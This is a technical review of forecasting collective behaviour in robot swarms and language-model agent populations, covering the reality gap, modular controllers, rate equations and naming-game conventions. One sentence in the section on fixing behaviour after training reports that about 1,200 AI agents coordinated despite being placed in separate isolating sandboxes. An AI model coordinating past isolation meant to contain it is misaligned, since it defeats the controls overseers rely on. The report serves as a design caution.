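A different search algorithm does not seem to explain why Vanilla beat EvoStick. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2012) tested this in *AutoMoDe* by training EvoStick's network with Vanilla's search. The combination never did better than EvoStick, and on real robots it did about as well as EvoStick at aggregation and worse at foraging.

A more serious weakness of the 2015 study is that it tested only one controller per method on each task. Ten runs of one controller show how much its performance varies, but give little idea of how good the method's next controller would be. All five students also came from the same laboratory, and Chocolate was tested on the same tasks that had exposed Vanilla's weakness.

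The second experiment reused the controllers that Vanilla and the restricted students had produced for the first. Vanilla's controller for the shelter task had crossed the reality gap satisfactorily in the first experiment, but showed a significant mismatch with simulation in the second. A forecast can evidently become inaccurate even when the controller stays the same. Between the experiments, the robots, batteries and lights had worn, and the researchers had updated the robots' firmware and rebuilt the arena in a different position. They don't say which change, if any, was responsible.

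### Testing more neural networks

In *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods*, Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021) avoided relying on one controller by having each method design ten for each of five missions, again for 20 e-pucks. The missions were choosing one of two black areas and gathering there, moving to a black area at the far end of the arena, foraging, gathering in a shelter, and passing through a gate in the right direction. Each mission lasted two or three minutes.

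The study compared nine neural methods with Chocolate and an untuned random walk. One of the nine was EvoStick, and the other eight were versions of three more advanced algorithms (CMA-ES, xNES and NEAT), some of which could also change the structure of the network. Each design had 200,000 simulation runs.

In simulation, the neural controllers performed about as well as Chocolate's and sometimes better, and every neural method was significantly better than the random walk. On real robots, all nine neural methods were significantly worse than Chocolate and only marginally better than the random walk. Chocolate's performance also fell, but by less. Any advantage one neural method had over another in simulation disappeared.

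The neural controllers also behaved differently on real robots, which tended to cluster, mostly against the walls. Hasselmann and colleagues think friction was the likely cause, because simulated robots slid past walls and one another while real ones got stuck. Simulated robots followed orderly circular paths, but some real ones followed squashed or irregular paths, probably because their sensors and motors differed slightly. Both problems got worse as robots crowded together. A rate equation that treats the robots as identical and well mixed would have the same difficulties.

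The random walk helps show why the neural controllers failed. Its robots drive straight until they meet an obstacle, turn for a random time, then drive on. Nobody tuned it in simulation, so it couldn't overfit to the simulator, and its score was almost the same on real robots. If the simulator had represented the robots' movement badly in general, this score should have changed. The neural controllers used the same simulator and robots, so their much larger losses must depend on how the search chose them. A search that compares networks by their simulated scores favours those that happen to benefit from the simulator's errors.

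This argument is good but incomplete, because the score could have stayed stable even if the simulator had modelled the light sensors badly. A robot on a random walk uses only its wheels and obstacle sensors, and small errors in a random movement leave it random. Chocolate's result partly addresses this problem, because its modules use the light sensors and the sensors for neighbours, and its controllers still worked satisfactorily on the real robots.

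Overfitting and simulator error are compatible explanations, because a search can overfit only to a simulator that differs from reality. The difference still matters for choosing a remedy. Making the friction model more accurate might fix these particular controllers, but another search could overfit to another error. Hasselmann and colleagues therefore recommend making the design method more robust. They suggest regularisation, which covers techniques that stop a model fitting its training conditions too closely, such as ending training early.

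### The size of the forecast errors

Numbers for these errors come from Ligot and Birattari (2022), in *On Using Simulation to Predict the Performance of Robot Swarms*. They collected 1,021 controllers from seven earlier studies, together with their scores on real e-pucks, and compared these scores with the forecasts of the simulator used in the design. For each controller they calculated

error = ((forecast score − real score) / real score)²

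The median error was almost 26 for neural controllers, 0.1 for modular ones and 0.08 for those designed by people. The square roots of these figures give the typical error relative to the real score. For neural controllers, the typical error was about five times the real score, usually because the forecast was about six times that score. The typical error was about 32 per cent for modular controllers and 28 per cent for human designs. An error of 32 per cent would still be too large for many uses, but a designer could plan around it.

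Ligot and Birattari also tested forecasts from a second simulator, which they call a pseudo-reality because it differed from the one used in the design. A controller that has overfitted to one simulator should do worse in another, even though neither is the real world. With the second simulator, the median forecast error fell from almost 26 to 1 for neural controllers but barely changed for modular ones, from 0.1 to 0.09. This is further evidence of overfitting. They had chosen the second simulator to reproduce a drop in performance they had already seen in two missions, but the new data covered 45 missions and 18 design methods, 16 of them automatic.

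Even so, a second simulator is a poor way to choose between controllers. Given two controllers from the same study, the design simulator identified the better one only 47 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and the second simulator did so 54 per cent of the time. An error of 1 also means that a typical forecast for a neural controller was still wrong by as much as the real score. Testing in a second simulator can detect fragile controllers with little effort before anyone builds a robot, but it can't replace tests on real robots.

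These figures don't independently confirm the two robot studies, because many of the 1,021 controllers come from those studies. The median also hides differences between missions, and an error measured relative to the real score becomes very large when that score is close to zero.

None of this work tested a rate equation. The forecasts came from simulations that followed every robot, and they predicted a task score rather than the number of robots in each state. A rate equation can be wrong even when the simulation is right, for instance because the robots clump together. A swarm could also reach the forecast score with a different division of robots among the states than in the simulation. The missions were simple and lasted no more than three minutes. The results give a modeller good reason to trust rates measured in simulation more when the controller is modular, but the equation still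 needs a separate check.

### Restricting the controller further

Behaviour trees, which originated in video games, are another way to combine modules. They arrange behaviours and conditions in branches that the controller checks in a set order. Ligot et al. (2020), in *Automatic modular design of robot swarms using behavior trees*, used them to build Maple, a method with the same modules and search as Chocolate.

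A Maple tree has up to four branches, each with one behaviour and one condition. The robot carries out the first behaviour until its condition is met, then moves to the next branch. After the last branch, it returns to the first. If the next branch's condition is already met, the robot skips that behaviour. This structure is much more restrictive than a finite-state machine, in which a behaviour can have four conditions for ending, and each can lead to a different state.

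Maple allows far fewer controllers than the state machine does. A full four-state machine has four behaviours and sixteen conditions, each chosen from six modules, which gives 6²⁰ combinations, or about 3.7 quadrillion, ignoring the parameters and the choice of where each transition leads. A full Maple tree has four behaviours and four conditions, which gives 6⁸ combinations, or about 1.7 million.

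Ligot et al. compared Maple, Chocolate and EvoStick at foraging and at gathering on one of two black areas, using ten controllers per method for each mission. At foraging, the three had similar scores in simulation, but EvoStick was significantly worse than the others on real robots. At gathering, EvoStick was significantly better than the others in simulation and significantly worse on real robots. Maple and Chocolate also lost some performance on real robots, but less than EvoStick. The advantage of modular controllers therefore doesn't seem to depend on using a finite-state machine.

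Ligot et al. then used simulation to study how the restriction affects the search. With 5,000 simulation runs per design, Maple beat Chocolate in both missions, presumably because it had far fewer possibilities to explore. With 200,000 runs, Chocolate was significantly better at foraging. Some of its controllers made robots leave the nest immediately, whether or not they had just dropped off an item, so that they searched only the part of the arena where food might be. This is a clear case of bias, because Maple allows only one condition for ending each behaviour and so couldn't have found this strategy however long it searched.

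Neither method solved the gathering mission. Even with the largest budget, the best median result was 13 of the 20 robots on the same black area. Robustness to the reality gap is of limited use if controllers built from the modules can't perform the mission.

Maple has an advantage for a designer who also wants a population-level model, because it has at most four switching conditions to measure, compared with sixteen. It would make sense to try the more restricted controller first and allow more transitions only if it performs too badly. The designer would then know how much the extra complexity improved performance.

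### Other robots and new modules

A modular controller also seems to transfer more easily between types of robot. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (Kegeleirs, Garzón Ramos and colleagues, 2023) used e-pucks and Mercator, a robot about three times as large. Both fit the same reference model, with speeds and sensor ranges roughly in proportion to their size. Chocolate and EvoStick produced 120 controllers for three missions, and the researchers tried each controller on both robots.

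In simulation, EvoStick's controllers performed better on the robot they were designed for, but Chocolate's performed better after transfer to another robot. The same reversal occurs between simulation and reality, but here both robots were simulated, so the realism of the simulator cannot explain it. Chocolate's controllers also transferred better between the physical robots. The best results came from running the design method again for the new robot, which takes only computer time. But these were preliminary experiments with three robots at a time, far too few to test a population-level model.

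A designer can extend the set of modules when a mission needs something new. Hasselmann, Robert and Birattari (2018) developed Gianduja, a version of AutoMoDe in which robots can communicate. On three missions with 20 real e-pucks, it performed significantly better overall than Chocolate and a neural method that could also communicate. Communication can be added without bringing back the problems of neural controllers, but a population-level model then has to account for another way robots influence one another.

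Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots*, added modules for displaying and following coloured lights. Five "shepherd" robots had to gather, disperse or herd ten "sheep" robots. The search had no access to the sheep's program and could determine their reactions only through simulation. Both the modular method and a neural one did better than human designers using the same modules. However, the sheep's program never changed, and neither method's controllers ran on real robots, where earlier neural controllers had failed.

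### Work from 2025 and 2026

Some recent results are more encouraging for neural controllers. *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms* (2026) trained swarm controllers to imitate demonstrations from people or from previously trained controllers. On real TurtleBot 4 robots, the controllers produced a recognisable version of the intended behaviour in every mission, except that one controller meant to disperse the robots gathered them instead. Scores changed in different ways between simulation and reality, and in a speed-control mission the robots did better in reality.

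The researchers attribute some of the discrepancy to a protective layer in the robots' hardware that the simulation left out. If they are right, a better simulator could narrow the gap further. They didn't test foraging on the real robots, partly because the robots lacked a ground sensor and because the controllers had not done particularly well at it in simulation. Getting a recognisable behaviour on real robots is also easier than predicting its score accurately. The result weakens the claim that learned controllers always fail on real robots, but it doesn't show that their performance is predictable.

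Designers can also restrict what a learning system takes into account. In *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026), simulated robots describe their situation with eight yes-or-no features. A learner that treats every combination of features as a separate state has 2⁸ = 256 states, while one that considers each feature separately has 2 × 8 = 16. If each feature had nine possible values, the numbers would be about 43 million and 72. The smaller representation makes learning more manageable, but it can't capture everything that depends on combinations of features. If the robots keep learning after deployment, a population-level model still has to include that learning.

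Very simple controllers let a designer map in advance where a forecast should hold. *Analytical Swarm Chemistry* (2025) used simulation to chart which parameter settings lead to which collective behaviour, and tested selected settings on wheeled TurboPi robots. Most behaviours appeared as expected. Milling, in which the robots circle together, was stable over a narrower range of settings on the robots than in simulation. A designer using such a chart should therefore choose settings well inside the region for the desired behaviour.

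*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) uses a neural network only to set how strongly a robot moves in particular directions, how much it wanders at random and how readily it changes state. A population-level equation can use these quantities, so the approach might combine some of a network's flexibility with a form that a modeller understands. But the network keeps changing them in response to the robot's sensor readings and memory, so a modeller would need to describe how the network sets them rather than measure them once and treat them as constant.

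## Deriving a population model from a modular controller

A probabilistic finite-state machine like those AutoMoDe produces already contains much of a rate equation. As Lerman and colleagues point out, a modeller can write the equations directly from the controller, without deriving them from the master equation. Each behaviour becomes a population state, and each condition for switching becomes a transition rate. The modeller then has to find the rates, decide which states to merge, and test the equations on runs not used to estimate the rates.

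### A three-state example

Suppose 20 e-pucks run a controller built from AutoMoDe's modules. A robot explores at random until it reaches black floor, where it stands still. In each 0.1-second time step, a standing robot sets off with probability 0.00125. It then moves away from other robots, ignoring the colour of the floor, and returns to exploring with probability 0.005 per step. The arena has one round black patch 0.5 metres across and 5 square metres of other floor, and the robots move at 0.1 metres per second.

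Two of the three rates come straight from the controller. Dividing each probability by the length of a step gives b = 0.0125 per second for leaving the patch and c = 0.05 per second for going back to exploring. The rate a at which an exploring robot finds the patch comes from geometry. To a robot heading in a random direction, the patch is a target 0.5 metres wide, so a is this width times the speed, divided by the floor area: 0.5 × 0.1/5 = 0.01 per second. With E, S and D for the average numbers of robots exploring, standing and dispersing, the equations are

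dE/dt = cD − aE

dS/dt = aE − bS

dD/dt = bS − cD

The number of robots in each state stops changing when the three flows are equal. That number is then proportional to the average time a robot spends in the state, which is 100 seconds for exploring, 80 for standing and 20 for dispersing. For 20 robots, the model therefore predicts 10 exploring, 8 standing and 2 dispersing. If all 20 start by exploring, the equations give 6.3 standing after one minute and 7.7 after two.

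The geometric rate is based on the assumption that exploring robots are spread evenly over the floor. The modeller can check the rate by counting how often robots enter the patch in trials. The relative error of a rate estimated from n events is roughly 1/√n, so 100 entries would give a to within about 10 per cent. Ten exploring robots would make that many entries in about 17 minutes. An error of 10 per cent in a changes the forecast number of standing robots by 0.4.

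The final test needs new runs, because a rate fitted to one set of runs also reflects chance variation in those runs. The number of standing robots in a single reading has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 2.2. The average over 30 runs has a standard error of 0.4, so a forecast that is off by one robot would probably be noticeable. The modeller should also try other group sizes. According to the equations, 40 per cent of the robots will be standing whether there are ten or forty of them. If the share falls as the group grows, the robots are probably getting in one another's way.

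### Merging and splitting states

A user who only wants to know how many robots are on the patch might merge exploring and dispersing into a single state, moving. Merging is exact when all the merged states have the same transition rate to each state outside the group. That isn't true here, because exploring robots go to the patch at 0.01 per second and dispersing robots don't go there. The merged rate has to be an average, which depends on the share of moving robots that are exploring. Once the robot counts have settled, 10 of the 12 moving robots are exploring, so the merged rate is 0.0083 per second.

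With this rate, the two-state model still settles at 8 standing robots. Its forecast after one minute is 5.7 instead of 6.3, because it treats some moving robots as dispersing from the start. This error is small compared with the variation between runs. But the merged rate holds only for the conditions in which the modeller calculated it. If *a* doubles, the three-state model forecasts 10.7 standing robots, while the two-state model with a doubled merged rate forecasts 11.4.

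In *A Macroscopic Probabilistic Model of Adaptive Foraging in Swarm Robotics Systems*, Liu, Winfield and Sa merged the nine states of a foraging controller into five. For example, they combined leaving home, walking at random and scanning the arena into a single searching state. However, they had to split collision avoidance into four states, because what a robot does after avoiding a collision depends on what it was doing before.

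### Waiting times, crowding and position

A rate equation needs the Markov property, which AutoMoDe's fixed-probability condition has and a timer lacks. If each robot in the example stood still for exactly 80 seconds, the forecast for the settled number of standing robots would still be 8, but no robot would leave the patch in the first 80 seconds. After one minute, 9 robots would be standing instead of 6.3, and the number would reach 11 before falling back.

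The foraging robots that Liu and colleagues modelled have time limits on searching and resting. The model therefore groups robots by the time step in which they entered a state, and moves each group to its next state when its time runs out. The robots also adapt these limits in response to collisions, their own success and their teammates' success. To include this, the model gives each new group a copy of the swarm's average limit, adjusts the copy while the group is in that state, and then feeds the change back into the average.

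Liu and colleagues compared the model with ten runs of eight simulated robots at each of five rates of food growth. It predicted the swarm's energy and the number of robots in each state reasonably well, although its energy predictions were further off at the lowest growth rate. They tested adaptation with only one set of adjustment factors. The model can't represent robots that remain different from one another for long, because every group starts from the same average.

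Crowding makes the rates depend on the number of robots. *Characterizing the Limits of Linear Modeling of Non-Linear Swarm Behaviors* (Harwell, Sylvester and Gini, 2021) revises an earlier foraging model that assumed evenly spread robots and randomly scattered objects. The revised model allows for clustered objects and has one freely fitted parameter, for interference between robots, instead of five. In simulation, it was accurate for both small and large swarms when robots rarely interfered with one another, and in some scenarios with more interference. But Harwell and colleagues say that, in general, nobody can determine in advance the density at which such a model will fail.

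Position matters even in the three-state example. A robot in the middle of the patch needs 2.5 seconds to drive off it, and 12 per cent of dispersing robots resume exploring before then. A robot that resumes exploring while still on black floor stops again immediately. Others resume close to the patch and find it sooner than the geometric rate implies, so the true number of standing robots would probably be above 8. Measuring a in trials would correct the forecast, but the designer would have to measure it again whenever the dispersal time changed.

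Another solution is to model how many robots are in each state at each place. Galstyan and colleagues generalised the rate equation in this way. They consider the general form too complex to be useful, but say it becomes much simpler when the robots' movement can be separated from their changes of state, as it often can. *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* uses an equation of this type:

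∂ρ_σ/∂t = −∇·(u_σρ_σ) + ∇·(D_σ∇ρ_σ) + R_σ(ρ)

Here ρ_σ is the density of robots in state σ. The first term on the right describes directed movement at velocity u_σ, the second describes random wandering of strength D_σ, and the third describes robots switching into and out of the state.

### Starting from the model

A designer can also choose the population equation first and derive the robots' rules from it. The model's assumptions then become requirements the robots must meet.

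In *Optimized stochastic policies for task allocation in swarms of robots* (Berman, Halasz and colleagues, 2009), the designer decides what share of the robots each task should have and chooses switching rates that make this division the equilibrium. Each robot then switches tasks at random, with probabilities set by these rates, without communicating.

A swarm of 100 robots can be divided into 30 on task A and 70 on task B by any rates of joining and leaving A that are in the ratio 3 to 7. With rates of 0.003 and 0.007 per second, the swarm approaches this division with a time constant of 100 seconds. Rates ten times as high reduce the time constant to 10 seconds, but the robots also switch tasks ten times as often after reaching the target. If every switch involves a one-minute journey, 20 of the 100 robots are travelling at any time with the slower rates, and 72 with the faster ones. Berman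 and colleagues therefore looked for rates that redistribute the robots quickly while limiting switching at equilibrium.

The average division converges to the target from any starting point if the rates are constant and robots can get from every task to every other, directly or through other tasks. Individual runs still vary, with a standard deviation of 4.6 robots on task A in this example. Berman and colleagues tested their policies in a simulation of 250 robots dividing themselves among four buildings.

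In *Robust optimal density control of robotic swarms*, Sinigaglia, Manzoni and colleagues (2022) calculated a velocity for each point in an arena where robots must spread out. They proved that the swarm's density converges to the same equilibrium from any initial distribution, again without communication. The equilibrium is a compromise between matching the target density and limiting the control effort, so it may differ from the target. The proof assumes that robots follow the prescribed velocities apart from random disturbances. The tests were numerical simulations.

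In property-driven design, the developer states precisely what properties the swarm must have, builds a model that satisfies them, implements it in simulation and then moves to real robots. The developer revises the model if a later phase contradicts it. Brambilla, Dorigo and Birattari (2014) present this method as an alternative to "code-and-fix" development, in which someone keeps adjusting the individual robots until the swarm behaves as intended.

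In *Property-driven design for swarm robotics*, Brambilla, Pinciroli and colleagues (2012) used the method to make robots gather in one of two black areas. They wanted to maximise the probability that all the robots would be in the same area within the first 1,000 seconds. Once gathered, the robots had to stay together for ten seconds with a probability of at least 0.67.

The model counts the robots in each black area and in the rest of the arena. For 50 robots there are 1,326 possible sets of counts, whereas tracking each robot's location would give 3⁵⁰ combinations, about 7 × 10²³. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) uses the same kind of counting, with six states, for robots working in a cloakroom.

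Brambilla and colleagues analysed the model with a model checker, a program that calculates the probability that a model satisfies a given property. They first gave robots a fixed probability of leaving a black area. Even with the best value, the probability of gathering in time was 0.75 for 10 robots, 0.15 for 20 and less than 0.0001 for 50. No group size met the ten-second requirement. If each of ten robots has a 5 per cent chance of leaving every second, the chance that all of them stay for ten seconds is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. They found these failures before anyone had programmed a robot to follow the rule. They then made robots more likely to stay when they sensed more neighbours, which improved the results for both properties.

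The calculated probabilities are guaranteed only for the model, which assumes that robots move between areas instantly, reach each area with a probability proportional to its size, and never obstruct one another. Brambilla and colleagues warn that interference may reduce performance, especially in larger groups. They also acknowledge that turning the model into a controller depends mainly on the developer's ingenuity and expertise.

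Reina, Valentini and colleagues (2015), in *A Design Pattern for Decentralised Decision Making*, provide a formula for that step. Their population model describes agents choosing between options of different quality, and is based on how honeybees choose a nest site. With x_i for the share of agents committed to option i and u for the uncommitted share,

dx_i/dt = γ_i u − α_i x_i + ρ_i x_i u − Σ_{j≠i} σ_j x_i x_j

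Uncommitted agents discover option i at rate γ_i. Its supporters abandon it at rate α_i and recruit uncommitted agents at rate ρ_i. In cross-inhibition, a supporter of option i that meets a supporter of another option j may become uncommitted again, at rate σ_j.

The designer converts a rate λ into a rule for an agent by multiplying it by the time step τ, which gives a probability of λτ per step. With a step of 0.2 seconds, a recruitment rate of 0.09 per second becomes a probability of 0.018 whenever an uncommitted agent meets a recruiter. The step must be short enough to keep all the probabilities below 1.

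The designer can also use the equation to help the group avoid choosing the worse option. If agents never abandon an option, agreement on the inferior option B is stable only when γ_A < γ_B + ρ_B. Reina and colleagues set the discovery rate to 0.6 times an option's quality and the recruitment rate to 0.1 times its quality. Agreement on B is then unstable whenever its quality is less than 0.6/0.7, or 86 per cent, of A's. In simulations where the qualities differed by more than 15 per cent, groups chose the better option at least 90 per cent of the time, except for groups of ten, where chance fluctuations were too large.

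The equation assumes a well-mixed group, so Reina and colleagues designed the agents' movements to keep the group mixed. In a second simulation, 500 mobile agents searched for two target areas but could interact only in a home area, to which they regularly returned. They left home and became able to interact again with fixed probabilities, so on average 10 per cent of them could interact at any time. The designer compensates for this limited contact by dividing the rates for recruitment and cross-inhibition by 0.1.

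The model and the simulation agreed closely, even when the better target was farther away. However, the discovery rate contained two parameters estimated from preliminary experiments, and the agents were points that couldn't collide. Fifty e-pucks, 10 per cent of 500, would cover about two-thirds of the home area.

### Decisions under bias

In *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases*, Zakir, Carletti and colleagues (2025) tested population models of two decision rules. Under the direct-switch rule, a robot copies the opinion of a randomly chosen neighbour. The other rule is cross-inhibition, under which only uncommitted robots adopt their neighbours' opinions. A fraction η of updates is "asocial", meaning that the information doesn't represent the swarm's opinions. It might come from a robot's own observation of the floor, a stubborn robot or an altered message. The basic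 equation for direct-switch is

da/dt = (1 − η)ab(q_a − q_b) + η(bη_a − aη_b)

where a and b are the shares of robots supporting each option, q_a and q_b are the options' qualities, and η_a and η_b are the proportions of asocial updates that favour each. Suppose the qualities are 1 and 0.92 and asocial updates favour both options equally. If η is zero, support for the better option approaches 100 per cent, but if η is 0.05, it settles at 77 per cent.

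The study used Kilobots, small, low-cost robots that move at about 1 centimetre per second. A Kilobot explores for an average of 100 seconds to estimate the quality of its option, then broadcasts its opinion for an average of up to 40 seconds, depending on that quality. It can influence others only while broadcasting. The basic equations merge the two phases, but a second set, specific to the robots, gives each opinion separate states for exploring and broadcasting. The robots draw the length of each phase from an exponential distribution, which keeps the transition rates constant.

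For 100 simulated Kilobots, the basic equations predicted the final division of opinion only qualitatively, while the robot-specific equations matched it closely. The difference between the merged states mattered because a robot's opinion has no effect on the others while it explores.

Zakir and colleagues also ran 24 trials with 50 physical Kilobots, three for each combination of rule, quality difference and bias. The results agreed qualitatively with the models but deviated slightly near full agreement, probably because robots got stuck at the edges of the arena. Three trials per condition are too few to measure the error precisely. Trials ended after 20 minutes, or once 70 per cent of the robots had supported one option for a minute, so the final shares may differ from the long-term equilibrium the equations predict.

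An accurate equation doesn't always give a single forecast, because under cross-inhibition there can be two stable majorities, one for each option. The starting shares and chance fluctuations determine which one a run reaches. Zakir and colleagues therefore simulated the random process described by the master equation, and found that larger swarms chose the worse option less often. The equations also represent stubborn robots, altered messages and independent observations with the same mathematical term, so a good fit can't identify which of them is affecting the swarm.

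### Automatically designed controllers

Few published studies, if any, seem to derive a rate equation from an automatically designed modular controller and test the equation against robots. The AutoMoDe studies described earlier didn't do this, and the studies above all used hand-written controllers. Such a test may exist, but a designer shouldn't assume the approach has passed one.

Deriving a population model should be feasible for many modular controllers. A fixed-probability condition gives a rate directly, and geometry gives a first estimate of the rate for a condition based on floor colour. Conditions that count neighbours are harder because their rates depend on how the robots cluster, which some behaviours change by moving robots towards or away from one another. The modeller would have to measure these rates with different numbers of robots.

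Rare transitions take a long time to measure. If a robot makes a transition once every 1,000 seconds on average, observing it 100 times takes about 83 minutes, even with 20 robots in the right state throughout. That is about 42 of the two-minute runs used to test Chocolate. Measuring the rates in simulation would be quicker, but the reality gap could make them inaccurate.

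## Fixing behaviour after training

A designer can keep measured rates valid by stopping the agents from changing after training, but this takes several decisions. On a simple robot, leaving the controller unchanged may be enough. An assistant built on a language model also has instructions, a memory, tools and other agents to talk to, and any of these can change its responses while its parameters, the numbers learned in training, stay the same.

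| What the designer fixes | What a population-level model can then assume | What can still change behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The same complete input always gives the same response probabilities | Anything that enters the input, including memory |
| Length and lifetime of memory | A limited list of states covers every agent | Files, shared logs and other agents' memories |
| Prompt, tools and sampling settings | Rates measured in tests apply in operation | The information a tool returns |
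| Communication links | Agents are independent, or influence one another only along known links | Links the designer has overlooked |
| Mix of agent versions | Each version has its own rates, in known proportions | The way versions respond to one another |

Individual choices stay random even if the designer fixes everything in the left-hand column, because a language model normally draws each word from a probability distribution. *Physics of Agents* ran each group four times with the same agents, question and network, and the runs often ended differently. Fixing behaviour means fixing the probabilities of these choices, and a rate equation requires only those probabilities.

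Designers need to check the communication links between agents as well as hold them fixed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents were coordinating in July 2026 despite being in separate sandboxes (environments meant to isolate them), so designers should test for independence instead of assuming it.

### Off-line and on-line design

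Off-line design fixes the parameters by finishing the controller before deployment, as AutoMoDe does, whereas on-line design continues while the robots operate. The review *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* describes the usual on-line method, in which each robot tries out several controllers, records their scores and sends the best controllers to other robots, which add them to their own collections. The sender or the receiver usually makes small random changes to each copy. In an early experiment, eight robots learned to approach a light this way.

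After off-line design, the robots usually run identical copies of one controller, so a modeller can use a single set of constant rates. During on-line design, each robot runs a different controller, so the rates differ between robots and change as the search continues. The robots also exchange controllers, which correlates their histories. A rate equation would have to track how all the controllers change, and the copying would cause the same problems as fast teaching did among Jung and colleagues' microrobots.

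On-line design lets the robots use information about their actual surroundings, but they have limited time and computing power, and the designer must exclude any controller that might damage them. The robots must also score their own performance using only local information. An off-line method, by contrast, can reward a swarm for the total number of robots in a shelter, which a single robot may be unable to count. According to the review, on-line studies have tackled simpler and less varied tasks, and it is still unclear which approach works better.

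The review describes experiments in which robots developed controllers partly in simulation and partly on the real machines, before a separate test. A designer could end such a trial by copying the best controller onto every robot and switching off the search for better ones. The modeller would then have identical robots with constant rates, but the controller would be adapted only to the conditions in the trial.

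### When the parameters are fixed but the memory changes

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, showed how much memory alone can change a group. Their language-model agents played the naming game in randomly chosen pairs, gaining 100 points if they picked the same word and losing 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five meetings, including both agents' choices and the points. The prompt didn't mention a larger group, and the models' parameters never changed.

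In the main experiment, 24 agents chose among ten letters. Groups built on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each settled on a single letter by about the fifteenth round, while those built on the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

To see how this happens, the researchers reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M, and measured how a Llama 3.1 agent responded to each possible memory of one meeting.

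| What the agent remembers | Probability that it chooses M |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.508 |
| It chose M and its partner chose M | 0.990 |
| It chose Q and its partner chose M | 0.951 |
| It chose M and its partner chose Q | 0.005 |
| It chose Q and its partner chose Q | 0.003 |

A single remembered meeting moves the probability from about a half to nearly 0 or nearly 1. A modeller who measured only new agents would predict a lasting even split, but the real groups agree on one letter.

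Including only the latest meeting in the model isn't enough either. Let m be the share of choices that are M. In a well-mixed group, an agent's latest meeting was a match on M with probability m², a match on Q with probability (1 − m)², and each kind of mismatch with probability m(1 − m). The share in the next round is therefore

m′ = 0.990m² + (0.951 + 0.005)m(1 − m) + 0.003(1 − m)²

From an even split, m slowly falls to about 0.06, so this model predicts near-agreement on Q. Real Llama 3.1 groups favour M. Their preference appears once agents remember two meetings, when the average probability of choosing M rises to 0.563. For example, an agent that failed with M and then with Q chooses M with probability 0.848, but an agent that failed with Q and then with M chooses Q with probability only 0.451. The tilt towards Q after one meeting is slight, and Flint Ashery and colleagues did not find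 it statistically significant. But repeating a small error like this every round leads the model to predict the wrong letter.

In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, Barrie and Törnberg (2025) doubt that these conventions are spontaneous. They described the game to 14 language models, ten times each. Most models' answers identified it as a coordination game and included the strategy of repeating a successful choice. The agents may therefore be reproducing research findings from their training data. Barrie and Törnberg also object that the simulation code makes agents drop their other words after a match, which would make agreement almost automatic. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that training data may shape the outcomes, but argues that researchers can still study genuine group dynamics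 in such populations.

A forecaster needs to know whether the agents' responses will stay the same, but doesn't need to know where they came from. However, if the agents agree quickly because they recognise a familiar game, their measured rates may not apply to an unfamiliar task. Recognising the game also doesn't explain why a group would prefer M to Q, and that preference is what a forecaster most needs to measure.

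### Forecasting new runs

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* made its forecasts without fitting a model to group runs. Its researchers took the probability of each word directly from the language model for every memory an agent could have. With two words and up to five remembered meetings, there are (4⁶ − 1)/3 = 1,365 possible memories. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, the rate equation is

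dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j)

where P_k(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting an agent with memory j.

They first tested this approach on three combinations of language model and word pair. They compared simulated agents, which drew words from the stored probabilities, with groups in which the language model made every choice, and the results matched closely. They then simulated large groups, which converged on the outcomes that the rate equation predicted. This is good evidence that the equation can forecast group behaviour, although the largest groups were simulated only from stored probabilities, because running a language model for every choice would have taken too much computation.

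The rate equation works less well for small groups, in which a few chance matches early on can decide the word. As the group grows, a larger share of runs ends on the same word. For one word pair, GPT-4o groups agreed on the favoured word in 63, 72, 98 and 100 per cent of runs at four increasing group sizes. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the language model and the words. For a group of 24, a designer should usually simulate individual meetings using the stored probabilities and forecast the chance of each outcome.

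*Physics of Agents* also made forecasts. Its 32 agents exchanged messages for eight rounds and saw only the latest messages, so their memory was short. The researchers fitted the model to changes over one round, then tested it on questions they had held back. Their accuracy measure gives equal weight to agents that changed their opinion and agents that didn't, so always predicting no change for the next round scores 50 per cent. The model scored between 75 and 86 per cent when forecasting one round ahead, and between 61 and 77 per cent when forecasting all eight rounds from the initial opinions.

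A simpler mean-field version of the model scored between 54 and 74 per cent when predicting one round ahead. Over all eight rounds, it scored within a point or two of the detailed model for some language models. Tracking individual agents therefore helped more with predicting the next round than with the longer forecasts a designer is likely to need.

The detailed model was better at forecasting the mix of outcomes across many groups, such as the share that would keep or reverse their initial majority. Its forecasts of these shares were off by an average of about three percentage points on mathematics questions and five on political ones. It also worked about as well for a group of 64 agents, half using GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek V4 Flash, so a known mix of language models doesn't necessarily make a forecast unreliable.

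*Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It fits two classic opinion models to agents' conversations. In the DeGroot model, each agent moves to a weighted average of the opinions it hears. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a lasting attachment to the agent's initial opinion. Both fitted DeepSeek V3 agents closely but Mistral Large agents poorly. A close fit shows that an equation can describe those conversations, but it doesn't show that the fitted weights would predict new ones. The Friedkin–Johnsen tests also used a different prompt, which allowed agents to consider their initial beliefs, so the fitted weights may not apply under another prompt.

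### Resets and bounded memory

An agent with a memory window of five meetings can't respond directly to anything older. A reset clears the whole memory, which returns the agent to its measured starting behaviour. If the program resets agents at random at a constant rate, the modeller only needs to add one transition from each memory state to the empty one.

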